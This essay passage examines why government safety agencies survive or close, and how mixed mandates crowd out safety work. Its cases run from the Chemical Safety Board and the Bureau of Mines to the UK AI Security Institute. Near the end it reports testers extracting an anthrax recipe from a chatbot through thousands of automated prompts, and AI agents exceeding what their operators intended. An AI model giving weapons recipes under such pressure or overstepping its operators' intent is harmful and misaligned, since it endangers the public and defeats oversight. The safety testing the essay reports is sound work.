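The Chemical Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board make a better comparison, because Congress modelled the first on the second. Both investigate accidents and recommend changes, and neither can fine companies or give them orders. Yet the transport board has been fairly secure for decades, while the chemical board has spent years fighting for its existence.

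WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) reports that Congress established the chemical board through a 1990 law because people were increasingly frustrated that existing agencies did not investigate major chemical disasters well enough. The White House now argues that the board duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replies that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke a rule. The board looks for root causes, including ones that no rule covers, such as fatigue or a poor safety culture. After a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in 2010, for instance, the board blamed poor planning, poor communication and deferred maintenance.

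President Trump has repeatedly proposed cutting the Chemical Safety Board's funding to zero since his first term. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that Congress has refused every time. But Congress has kept the board's budget at $14.4 million since 2023 while prices rose.

On May 26, 2026, an implosion at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board began investigating within a day. In June, a House committee was due to debate a plan to cut the board's budget to about $8.2 million. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview and sits on the committee, promised to fight for the board's funding. The committee then approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

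The timing fits the argument that a disaster makes the value of a narrow safety body obvious, but doesn't prove it, because Congress had also rescued the board in earlier years.

In early December 2026, the board is open but has no full-year budget. A stopgap law funds federal agencies until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Talks on funding after that date were deadlocked in late November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

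Three of the board's seats were also vacant, according to a post by Gluesenkamp Perez quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*. The board still does some work in public. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that the board issued a new warning in November about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely. Its recommendations to EPA and OSHA on the subject had been open for more than two years.

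Breadth of task can't explain why the transport board is more secure, because both boards do the same kind of work. One likely reason is that different people benefit from that work. The transport board covers aircraft, trains, ships, roads and pipelines, and members of Congress fly often. Airlines and aircraft makers also need passengers to trust them. Chemical accidents mostly hurt workers and people who live near plants, many of them poor.

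The transport board is also about ten times as large. The chemical board has openly criticized the Trump administration's plan to loosen chemical safety rules, which may have given the White House another reason to dislike it.

### The Bureau of Mines

Congress founded the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after a series of mine disasters, and the Bureau's mission grew for decades. The U.S. Department of the Interior, which housed the Bureau, listed its work in a report for 1995. The list included research on mine safety and the environment, information on more than 100 minerals in over 185 countries, analysis of proposed laws, and helium production. If having many tasks protects an agency, the Bureau should have been hard to close.

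An official history of mining research by CDC, the US public health agency, dates the decline of the Bureau of Mines to 1973, when a new agency took over its power to enforce safety rules. Over the next four years the Bureau lost other functions to new energy bodies, and President Ford vetoed a bill that would have abolished it. By 1995 these losses had become an argument for closure. A congressional aide quoted in The Seattle Times' *Bureau Of Mines Buried Like Underground Cave-In* (1995) said the Bureau was a target because other agencies had "slowly siphoned off" its work.

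The Bureau was also a poor fit for its parent department, the Department of the Interior, which looks after public land that mining digs up. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in 1990 that this conflict apparently left the Bureau without strong support in the executive branch or at congressional hearings. The Bureau had many tasks, but most of them served the mining industry. In 1994 the Council pointed to another weakness, that this primary customer had a worsening public image.

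The Bureau tried to adapt with a 1994 plan to "reinvent" itself, which moved money towards environmental research, an area closer to the department's interests. The 1995 budget plan cut health and safety research by about 12% and raised environmental research by 25%. This angered the mining industry, whose trade association complained that the Bureau was ignoring a primary customer and asked it to scrap the plan. The Bureau was therefore quarrelling with its main ally just before Republicans who had promised to abolish it took control of Congress.

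In June 1995 a House subcommittee called for the Bureau's "orderly termination". The subcommittee noted that the administration had cut its own planned request for the Bureau from $152 million to $132 million, and took this as a lack of commitment. In July the House voted to fund only an orderly closure. The Senate's bill would have kept the Bureau open, but negotiators from the two chambers agreed in September to close it.

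The Bureau did have defenders. In a speech, *An Appeal to Preserve the U.S. Bureau of Mines*, the Minnesota Democratic congressman Oberstar (1995) stressed how much the country depends on minerals. Members of both parties from mining states tried to save the Bureau, and The Northern Miner's *U.S. Bureau of Mines axed* says the industry campaigned well. Recycling Today's *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* argues that the Bureau's lobby was too weak. Being part of a large department didn't help much either, because the Interior Secretary had to choose which of his programmes to protect.

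The US Bureau of Mines had 90 days to shut down. According to Murphy's *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines*, about 1,200 people lost their jobs and about 600 moved to other agencies. The Interior Department estimated the job losses at closer to 1,000 and said that programmes worth almost $100 million, or 66% of the total, had ended.

What happened to the work varied a great deal:

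- Mineral statistics went to the US Geological Survey, which kept publishing the main yearbooks.
- Materials research in Oregon and environmental research in Pittsburgh went to the Department of Energy.
- The helium programme went to the Bureau of Land Management, to await privatization.
- The division that analysed regulation and policy closed, as did six of the nine research centres.
- Mine-safety research in Pittsburgh and Spokane went first to the Department of Energy and then to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which is part of CDC. Safety research in Denver and Minneapolis ended.

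The safety researchers did better than most of their colleagues. CDC's *Transfer of Bureau of Mines Health and Safety Research Programs*, a report to Congress, counts 413 posts that moved to NIOSH in October 1996. By these rough figures, those posts were less than a quarter of the Bureau's staff but more than two thirds of the jobs that survived.

Several things probably helped the programme survive. Laws passed in 1969 and 1977 called for federal research on mine safety, so the work had a justification that didn't depend on the Bureau. NIOSH was already a suitable host, and its director, Linda Rosenstock, had argued strongly for taking the programme. Congress then told NIOSH to keep the unit together and recommended that its head report directly to the institute's director.

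After taking over the research, NIOSH put more effort into dust, noise and the tracking of injuries and disease, and less into fires, explosives and collapsing ground. It also moved some attention from underground coal mines to surface mines and other minerals. NIOSH justified these changes with data on what was hurting miners, and it may well have been right. But the new host chose different priorities, and a record showing only that the function survived would omit that.

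The safety programme still exists 30 years after the Bureau closed, despite staff cuts in 2025. NIOSH's *About Mining Safety and Health* listed both sites in October 2026.

The Bureau's overlap with other agencies gave opponents a reason to close it, but also let those agencies take over parts of its work. Once the most valued work could continue elsewhere, its users had less reason to save the rest. Some of them still seem to have missed having one agency. According to Mining Weekly's *US miners push Washington to revive long-dormant Bureau of Mines* (2024), mining trade groups planned a campaign to bring the Bureau back.

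The chemical board's work might fare worse if the board closed. EPA and OSHA could take over its subject, but they are regulators and might not keep looking for root causes.

These four cases show that broad agencies can close and narrow ones can last for decades, but not how often either happens. They aren't a fair sample, because these agencies are well known for the fights over them or for the famous accidents they investigate. The same Congress closed both the Office of Technology Assessment and the Bureau of Mines, so the two closures are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Knowing what happened to an agency can also bias whether we call it "narrow" or "broad". A proper test would score the breadth of many agencies' mandates before anyone knew their fate.

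### The 2025 layoffs

Studies of the 2025 federal layoffs come close to such a test, but they examine agencies' politics rather than the breadth of their mandates. Early that year, the new Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) coordinated mass layoffs across the government. Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, looked at which agencies it targeted, using a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives rated agencies as liberal or conservative. The survey predates the layoffs, so they could not have influenced the ratings.

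Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduces his analysis for 118 agencies. The estimated chance that an agency had layoffs was

P = −1.140 − 0.210 × ideology + 0.020 × ln(staff) + 0.056 × ln(budget)

Ideology runs from −2 for the most liberal to +2 for the most conservative. In the model, an agency one point more liberal than another of the same size was 21 percentage points more likely to have layoffs. The estimated effect of staff size was too small to distinguish from zero. Each doubling of the budget raised the risk by about 4 percentage points.

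Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, checked this with a newer measure of ideology. He asked three language models, all released before the layoffs, which of two agencies people see as more liberal. He asked three times about each of the 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies and turned the answers into scores. Their correlations with the 2014 survey ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

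In layoff data updated to May 12, 2025, ideology again predicted which agencies had layoffs, but staff size and budget were not significant predictors. Wu also found that agencies seen as "knowledge institutions", which produce or spread knowledge, were more likely to have layoffs, even after he controlled for ideology and size.

Both studies record only whether an agency had forced layoffs, so they can't show which agencies lost the most people overall. Baehler, a public administration scholar at American University, cites official figures that count only 24,000 of the 322,000 departures from the government in 2025 as involuntary, though some of the others surely left under pressure.

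Total staff figures show a similar pattern for science. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the National Science Foundation lost over 30% of its staff and the National Institutes of Health about 20%, compared with about 10% for the whole civilian workforce. But NASA lost only 12%, so losses varied among research agencies.

On the evidence so far, the perceived political leaning of US agencies explains the cuts to them better than the breadth of their mandates does. Talking Points Memo's *5 Points on the Trump Admin’s Threatened—And Real—Government Shutdown Layoffs* reports that the president promised in October 2025 to cut "Democrat Agencies". The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the Education Department and the foreign aid agency USAID had the steepest job cuts of the major agencies. Both ran many programmes for many kinds of people, but that breadth was not enough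 to protect them.

Even when people agree that an agency has failed, their party can determine what they want done about it. In the early 1950s, investigations found outside influence on loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. According to Lewis, both parties agreed on the problem. Democrats mainly wanted to put the agency under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

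Still, nobody has added breadth to these models. Staff and budget are poor substitutes for it, since an agency can be large and do only one thing. Ideology, staff and budget together explain only about 27% of the variation in Bonica's data, so other causes could account for much of the rest.

The breadth of an agency's mandate and its association with a party may not be separate causes, because an agency's tasks affect which party likes it. The American AI office began under Democrats, but its work against foreign regulation suits the Trump administration. That could make the office look less like a leftover from the previous government. But this would protect the safety work only if the office still had the staff and freedom to do it.

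## How safety work competes with other tasks inside one agency

An agency can have loyal supporters and a secure budget and still do little safety work, because its other tasks compete for the same staff, money and attention. Economists have a standard model of how people and organizations divide effort between tasks, which helps explain when an extra task crowds out safety work and when it makes that work easier.

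### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) describes a "principal" (such as an employer or legislature) that gives several tasks to an "agent" (such as an employee or government agency). The principal can't observe effort directly, so it has to reward whatever results it can measure.

One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills in the tests, but they might take the time from creative thinking and writing, which tests measure badly. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.) Critics of such plans preferred a fixed salary. In the model, a fixed salary can be better even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

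The same problem can arise in an agency that does safety work and one other task. Call its effort on safety s and its effort on the other task o. Each unit of effort earns a reward, a_s for safety and a_o for the other task. The reward might be a bigger budget, praise from a minister or the staff's own satisfaction. Effort also has a cost, which in a simple version of the model is

cost = (s² + o²)/2 + g·s·o

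Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort is more of a strain than the one before. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same engineers. If g is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when inspectors learn things on site visits that help their research.

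The agency adds safety effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when s + g·o = a_s. For the other task, the condition is o + g·s = a_o. Solving the two equations together gives

s = (a_s − g·a_o)/(1 − g²)

These are some results when the reward for safety is always 0.4:

| Situation | g | Reward for other task | Safety effort | Other effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the only task | – | – | 0.40 | – |
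| Tasks don't interact | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tasks compete | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Tasks compete, other task better rewarded | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tasks help each other | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

Adding a second task that competes with safety work cuts safety effort by two thirds, even though the reward for safety is unchanged. If the reward for the second task then rises to 0.8, safety effort stops. A minister could therefore end an agency's safety work just by rewarding another task more. But when the two tasks help each other, adding the second more than doubles safety effort. A broad mandate can weaken or strengthen safety work, depending on which tasks it combines.

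When the tasks compete, restoring safety effort to 0.40 requires a large change in rewards. The principal could raise the reward for safety from 0.4 to 0.6, or cut the reward for the other task from 0.6 to 0.2. With that cut, the agency would do none of the other work.

### Why safety might earn a smaller reward

A legislature could value both tasks equally and still reward safety less, because safety is harder to measure. If the tasks don't interact, the best reward for each one, with the cost function above, is

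a = B/(1 + rσ²)

B is the value of one more unit of effort, σ² is the size of the measurement error and r is how much the agent dislikes risk. When measurement is poor, much of the reward depends on luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. Suppose B is 1 for both tasks. If rσ² is 1.5 for safety and 0.67 for the other task, the best rewards are 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for the other task, as in most of the table.

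Those rewards are a mistake if the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the principal can't measure one of two competing tasks at all, it can encourage that task only by rewarding the other one less. Suppose that staff do safety work purely out of professional pride, which is worth 0.4 to them, and that g is 0.5. The best reward for the other task then falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Safety effort rises from 0.13 to 0.31, and effort on the other task falls from 0.53 to 0.18.

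Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how to divide many small tasks between two agents. In their model, one agent should get all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the rest, with weak rewards. This is an argument for a separate safety office, but it assumes that the principal can divide the tasks however it likes. They say their model best fits pay over a short period, such as sales commissions, and that applying it more widely stretches it.

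### Biber on agencies with several goals

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Biber applies this theory to American federal agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal if it is both hard to measure and in conflict with one that is easier to measure. A goal that is hard to measure may still do well enough if work on the agency's main goal happens to help it.

In Biber's account, an agency can neglect safety even if its staff want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't see how well they are doing. This can happen without "capture", a common explanation for weak regulators, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

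His main example is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are hard even to find. The Service kept focusing on timber for many years and was slow to collect information about its other goals. It changed substantially only in the late 1980s and the 1990s, partly because it had hired people from a wider range of professions.

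One objection is that Congress may have got what it wanted. Members from timber states had a lot of influence over the Service's budget and pushed it to cut more trees. Biber accepts this but also points to resistance inside the Service and to many cases in which Congress tried to correct an agency's priorities.

Biber considers several remedies:

- Congress can take a decision back. In 1964 it reserved for itself the power to create wilderness areas, but it has too little time to do this often.
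- It can split the agency. This works badly when the tasks involve the same place or the same people. He calls it "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation on the same land.
- It can try to change the agency's culture. A law that took effect in 1970 made agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, and many hired biologists to do so. Some managers then kept those biologists away from important decisions.
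- It can have a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or even block them. A power to block is more effective but leads to more lawsuits and delay.

Government also has weaker tools than those in the model. A company can adjust a salesperson's commission, but Congress has to hold hearings, change budgets or take away powers, all of which take up its time.

### Carrigan's evidence and his reply

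Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012) tested whether agencies with mixed mandates do worse. Carrigan averaged the scores that the White House budget office gave to federal programmes between 2002 and 2008, which gave each of 144 agencies a score from 0 to 100 for how well it met its goals.

The budget office gave the 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work an average score of 47.9, compared with 56.9 for the rest. The gap was similar, 9.5 points, when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and allowed for their funding. He also found that the budget office, then under George W. Bush, gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation, but allowing for this did not remove the gap.

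One of his results doesn't fit Biber's theory well. If mixed agencies neglect regulation in favour of other goals, their regulatory programmes should score worse than their other programmes, but the two groups scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. Mixed agencies seem to do everything a little worse, rather than sacrificing one task for another. The scores are a weak test, though, because the theory is about goals that outsiders can't measure well, and officials won't mark an agency down for neglecting safety if they can't see the neglect.

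Carrigan next looked at whether staff were confused about their priorities. In a government survey, 29% of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. This difference explained part of the gap in performance, but most of the gap remained.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. The study comes closer than most research to measuring breadth directly. It suggests that the number of tasks matters less than whether two of them conflict, though it examined agencies' performance and not their survival.

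Even so, Carrigan doesn't conclude that governments should split up every mixed agency. His book *Structured to Fail?*, which grew out of his dissertation, argues that two goals can conflict while the work behind them overlaps. The US Federal Reserve, for example, both sets interest rates and supervises banks. Critics feared it might use interest rates to protect struggling banks it supervised. But two of its chairmen, Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, defended the arrangement, and supporters said close contact with banks gave the Fed information it needed to set rates. In 2010 Congress left most supervision with the Fed but moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

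An agency can keep its conflicting tasks apart by giving them to different teams, perhaps in different cities. Carrigan warns that this separation also stops the teams from sharing what they know. He thinks this is one reason agencies with mixed tasks do badly even when their staff understand their goals. He also argues that politicians and the public often decide which goal takes priority, so regulation doesn't always come second.

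Biber and Carrigan both think that splitting agencies has limited use, although their titles suggest more disagreement. They differ mainly on why safety work loses out to an agency's other tasks. Biber stresses measurement and the agency's habits, while Carrigan puts more weight on what elected politicians ask for.

### Nuclear power

A 1954 U.S. law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly claimed that the Commission's safety rules were too weak to prevent a disaster.

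Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and responsibility for developing nuclear power to a separate research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split did not change attitudes immediately. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. John Kemeny chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident, which reported in October that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. This fits Biber's point about culture, since the people who moved to the new body had learned their jobs in the old one.

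A safety agency with a single task can still have a conflict of interest if its parent ministry has a different task. Japan's nuclear safety agency had a fairly narrow job but sat inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Carrigan notes that within five months of the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the government decided to move nuclear oversight to the environment ministry.

### Offshore drilling

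The history of the Minerals Management Service is less straightforward. The United States has combined its offshore oil tasks, separated them and combined them again, and officials had a plausible reason each time.

Before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management handled the first stages of leasing the seabed to oil companies, and the US Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected the government's share of the revenue. An official commission concluded that the Survey, a scientific body, collected money so badly that it was losing several hundred million dollars a year. In this case, revenue collection lost out to science. The House Appropriations Committee also complained that dividing the work had led to "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

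Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service in January 1982. It collected revenue from oil and gas on federal land and at sea, leased areas of the seabed, and regulated drilling safety there.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil leaked over three months. According to the 2026 news article *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*, federal investigations found that the Service had grown too close to the industry and that its structure favoured energy development over safety and the environment.

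The department's inspector general had already reported in 2008 that staff had taken gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with employees of energy companies (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). A second report in May 2010 described inspectors in Louisiana who had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from drilling companies, mostly before 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had previously worked for oil companies, and that some had been friends with the industry's staff all their lives.

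Within weeks of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the Service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and that he would divide it. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

Salazar's diagnosis covers two possible conflicts, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that collecting revenue made the Service reluctant to restrain drilling. Carrigan found little sign of this in the agency's records. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado and the inspectors mostly near the Gulf. The two halves competed for money, and offshore work generally got less in years when revenue collection got more. They also cooperated badly. Reports in 2007 and 2008 found that the offshore half had failed to pass on production data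 that the revenue auditors needed.

Critics also pointed out that Congress let the Service keep some income from oil leases, but this income came only from leases that weren't yet producing oil, and Congress capped the amount in advance. If this affected inspectors at all, it should have made them slightly slower to approve drilling.

The second conflict, between leasing and safety, is more convincing because the same offshore division did both and its teams worked closely together. Carrigan accepts that the conditions for a conflict existed, but argues that political pressure explains why safety suffered rather than leasing. A 1995 law cut the fees on deep-water oil to encourage drilling, and a 2006 law required the Service to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Between 1997 and 2009, the budget for leasing and environmental work grew by 50% after inflation,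 while the budget for regulation grew by 28%. Carrigan found no congressional hearings on offshore regulation in the years before the spill.

In the model, this looks like a rise in a_o, the reward for the other task, with little change in a_s, the reward for safety work. A separate safety body would then have been better protected, because it would have had no leasing to be rewarded for. Carrigan doubts this because he thinks the same politicians would have pressured a separate regulator too, which would mean a lower a_s. Both could be right, since a separate body protects safety staff from competition with other work but can't make politicians value safety.

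The split lasted less than 15 years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* cites better coordination and less duplication, much like the reasons given in 1982. An association of offshore companies told AP that two overlapping agencies had naturally caused delays and inconsistencies. Environmental groups expect the merger to weaken safety. Two days before the order, leading Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate that risk, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office.

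According to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), all staff, powers and rules pass to the new agency, which will start work in phases. Its director has nine months to settle the structure and a year to report on expanding safety inspections. The acting director, Matthew Giacona, also runs the leasing bureau. It's too early to know what will happen to the inspections. In an earlier book, Carrigan warned of a harmful cycle in which governments create agencies with mixed mandates, break them up and later create them again.

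### Aviation

Congress removed a conflict between the Federal Aviation Administration's legal duties without splitting up the agency. A 1958 law had told the agency both to promote civil aviation and to make it safe. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds as one of the causes. The Board had recommended changes after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided the benefits didn't justify the cost. This is close to the situation in the model, because airlines could easily show what the equipment would cost, while the benefit was protection from a fire that might never happen.

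Later in 1996, Congress changed the law to give safety a higher priority and reduce the agency's promotional role. But under the text in force in 2000, which Biber quotes, the agency's head still had to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In its final report in September 2020, a House committee blamed Boeing's mistakes and secrecy but also found that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking of the aircraft on its behalf, partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the design. Changing the agency's duties would not have removed its need for Boeing's expertise, so the case is only weak evidence about mixed mandates. It does show that a narrower mandate is not enough if the regulator depends on the industry for expertise.

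### Disaster relief

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a conflict with its parent department, rather than one between promotion and safety. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 to bring together the government's disaster work. It was independent until March 2003, when it joined the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the September 11, 2001, terrorist attacks.

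Preparing for terrorism has a lot in common with preparing for storms, since both require ambulances, radios and evacuation plans. But the US Department of Homeland Security rewarded the two very unevenly. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that nearly three quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services went to programmes that focused explicitly on terrorism.

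Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the next month and killed more than a thousand people. A House committee reported in February 2006 that the department and FEMA had had too few trained and experienced staff. A Senate committee recommended replacing FEMA with a stronger agency, still inside the department. Congress instead kept FEMA, returned preparedness work that the department had moved elsewhere, and limited the secretary's power to take away FEMA's functions.

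The move into Homeland Security was probably only part of the cause of FEMA's troubles. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and it improved greatly in the following years under a director with disaster experience. Still, its troubles show that tasks can help each other in practice while competing for money. The simple model can't describe both effects with a single value of g.

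### An office that tests AI models and promotes the industry

An office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and also helps AI companies grow would have to restrain and support the same companies, the arrangement that Carrigan found most harmful. Both tasks would need the few engineers who understand the latest models. If testing is voluntary, a harsh report might also make a company less willing to share its next model.

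Promotional work would probably also bring more political reward than testing, because a minister can announce a new investment or a signed agreement, but nobody can count the attacks prevented when testers found a flaw. The office could win more supporters through its promotional work and become harder to close, while its staff did less and less testing.

Other combinations of tasks could help safety testing. People who write technical standards for AI have to work out how to measure what a model does, and testers need the same skill. Companies may also be more open with an office they know from standards work. So testing probably fits better with standards than with promotion, even though either one broadens the mandate.

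A government that wants both to test AI models and to promote the industry could give the testers their own managers and budget, and avoid judging them on anything related to the industry's growth. The testers would then lose some contact with colleagues who know the companies well. The government could also make testing more visible by publishing how many models the office has tested. But staff could then reach a target with quick, routine tests and neglect the slow search for dangers nobody has thought of yet, a problem similar to the one created by paying teachers by test scores. It would be harder to game a count of the serious flaws that outside experts find, and the office had missed, when they retest a sample of the models.

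## Safety units placed inside larger bodies

Most governments that test AI models do so through a small unit inside a much larger body. Even if the unit has a single purpose, the larger body has many, usually including promoting economic growth.

### What a host provides and what it costs

A safety unit inside a larger body is normally not a separate legal entity. The host employs its staff, signs its contracts and buys its computers. An independent body may need a law, a board, a payroll and purchasing rules before it can test anything, whereas a unit can start once a minister has found some money and a few experts. The host may also have things that AI testers would struggle to get alone, such as security clearances, or colleagues who know which steps in making a nerve agent are hard.

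A host body can also protect a safety unit politically. If a test result annoys a powerful company, a minister can defend the people who ran the test.

In return, the host sets the priorities. It can move the unit's engineers to a more urgent project or stop them from publishing. It can also absorb the unit without announcing a closure, by spreading its experts across other teams until little more than the name is left. Small units in very large departments may be the most at risk. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites research by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, on the giant ministries of the past. Later governments broke them up because they were too complex to run and because larger economic sectors crowded out smaller ones.

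### The British institute and its first host

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. (Foundation models are large, general models such as those behind chatbots.) The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce and was still chair of the institute in 2026.

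The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created only that February. An unusual team probably fit in easily there, because the department had few established practices to impose on it. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, the institute's staff were mostly technical, and its purpose was to keep sudden advances in AI from surprising Britain and the rest of the world.

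A New York Times report from May 2026, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, but it gave them a list of materials and a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The institute's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in only about six hours. They pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

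Labour won the July 2024 general election, eight months after the institute opened, and kept the institute open. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) said it had tested more than 30 advanced models by November 2025. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Safety testing survived a change of governing party, though the new government had never opposed it.

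### From "Safety" to "Security"

On February 14, 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the office the AI Security Institute. He insisted its work "won't change", but his department said it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

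Kyle explained the change ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He said the new name fitted the priorities the team had always had. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also continue research on loss of control, because danger might come from the models themselves. His department would deal with bias separately, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe to adopt.

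Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms that the UK AI Safety Institute would no longer work on. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It argued that advanced models pose distinct risks when armed forces and security agencies use them, partly because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

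People disagree about whether the office's mandate grew or shrank. The OECD's entry on the office, *AI Security Institute* (2026), describes the new mandate as broader because it covers both safety and security. Critics saw it as narrower, and Kyle saw no change. This disagreement over one well-documented office suggests that scoring the breadth of many agencies' mandates would be hard.

The institute is probably best described as having given up some subjects and gained some partners. Under Kyle's plan it would work with the defence laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The links to the intelligence world are also personal. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's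 interim director in September 2025.

These partners give the institute allies inside government who might defend it if a minister wanted to close it. If it did close, the cyber security centre could probably take over its tests of hacking ability, and the defence laboratory could take over those on chemical and biological weapons. No other British government body is an obvious place for its research on loss of control, so that work would be the most likely to end with the institute.

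The subjects that left the institute may have been less secure with the host. The department that Kyle said would handle bias lasted only another 17 months. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the break-up, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigns online safety and misinformation to the culture department but does not mention bias or AI assurance. That work may well continue, but an outsider can't easily find out where.

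### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science department on his first day. A British prime minister can rearrange departments like this without an act of Parliament. Much of the science and innovation work went to an enlarged business department. The AI Security Institute survived the abolition of its first parent department and moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government.

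The press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* places the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same office contains an AI Taskforce meant to improve public services and "unlock growth". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads the taskforce and speaks for the institute in Parliament. The institute's mandate is still narrow, but the minister above it now has to both promote AI and warn people about it.

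So far the minister has both promoted AI and disclosed its risks. In a written statement on September 7, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) began with economic growth and scientific breakthroughs. He then told MPs about a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one that the institute itself had reported. He disclosed them even though a minister who wants the public to trust AI has some reason to keep quiet about such embarrassing incidents.

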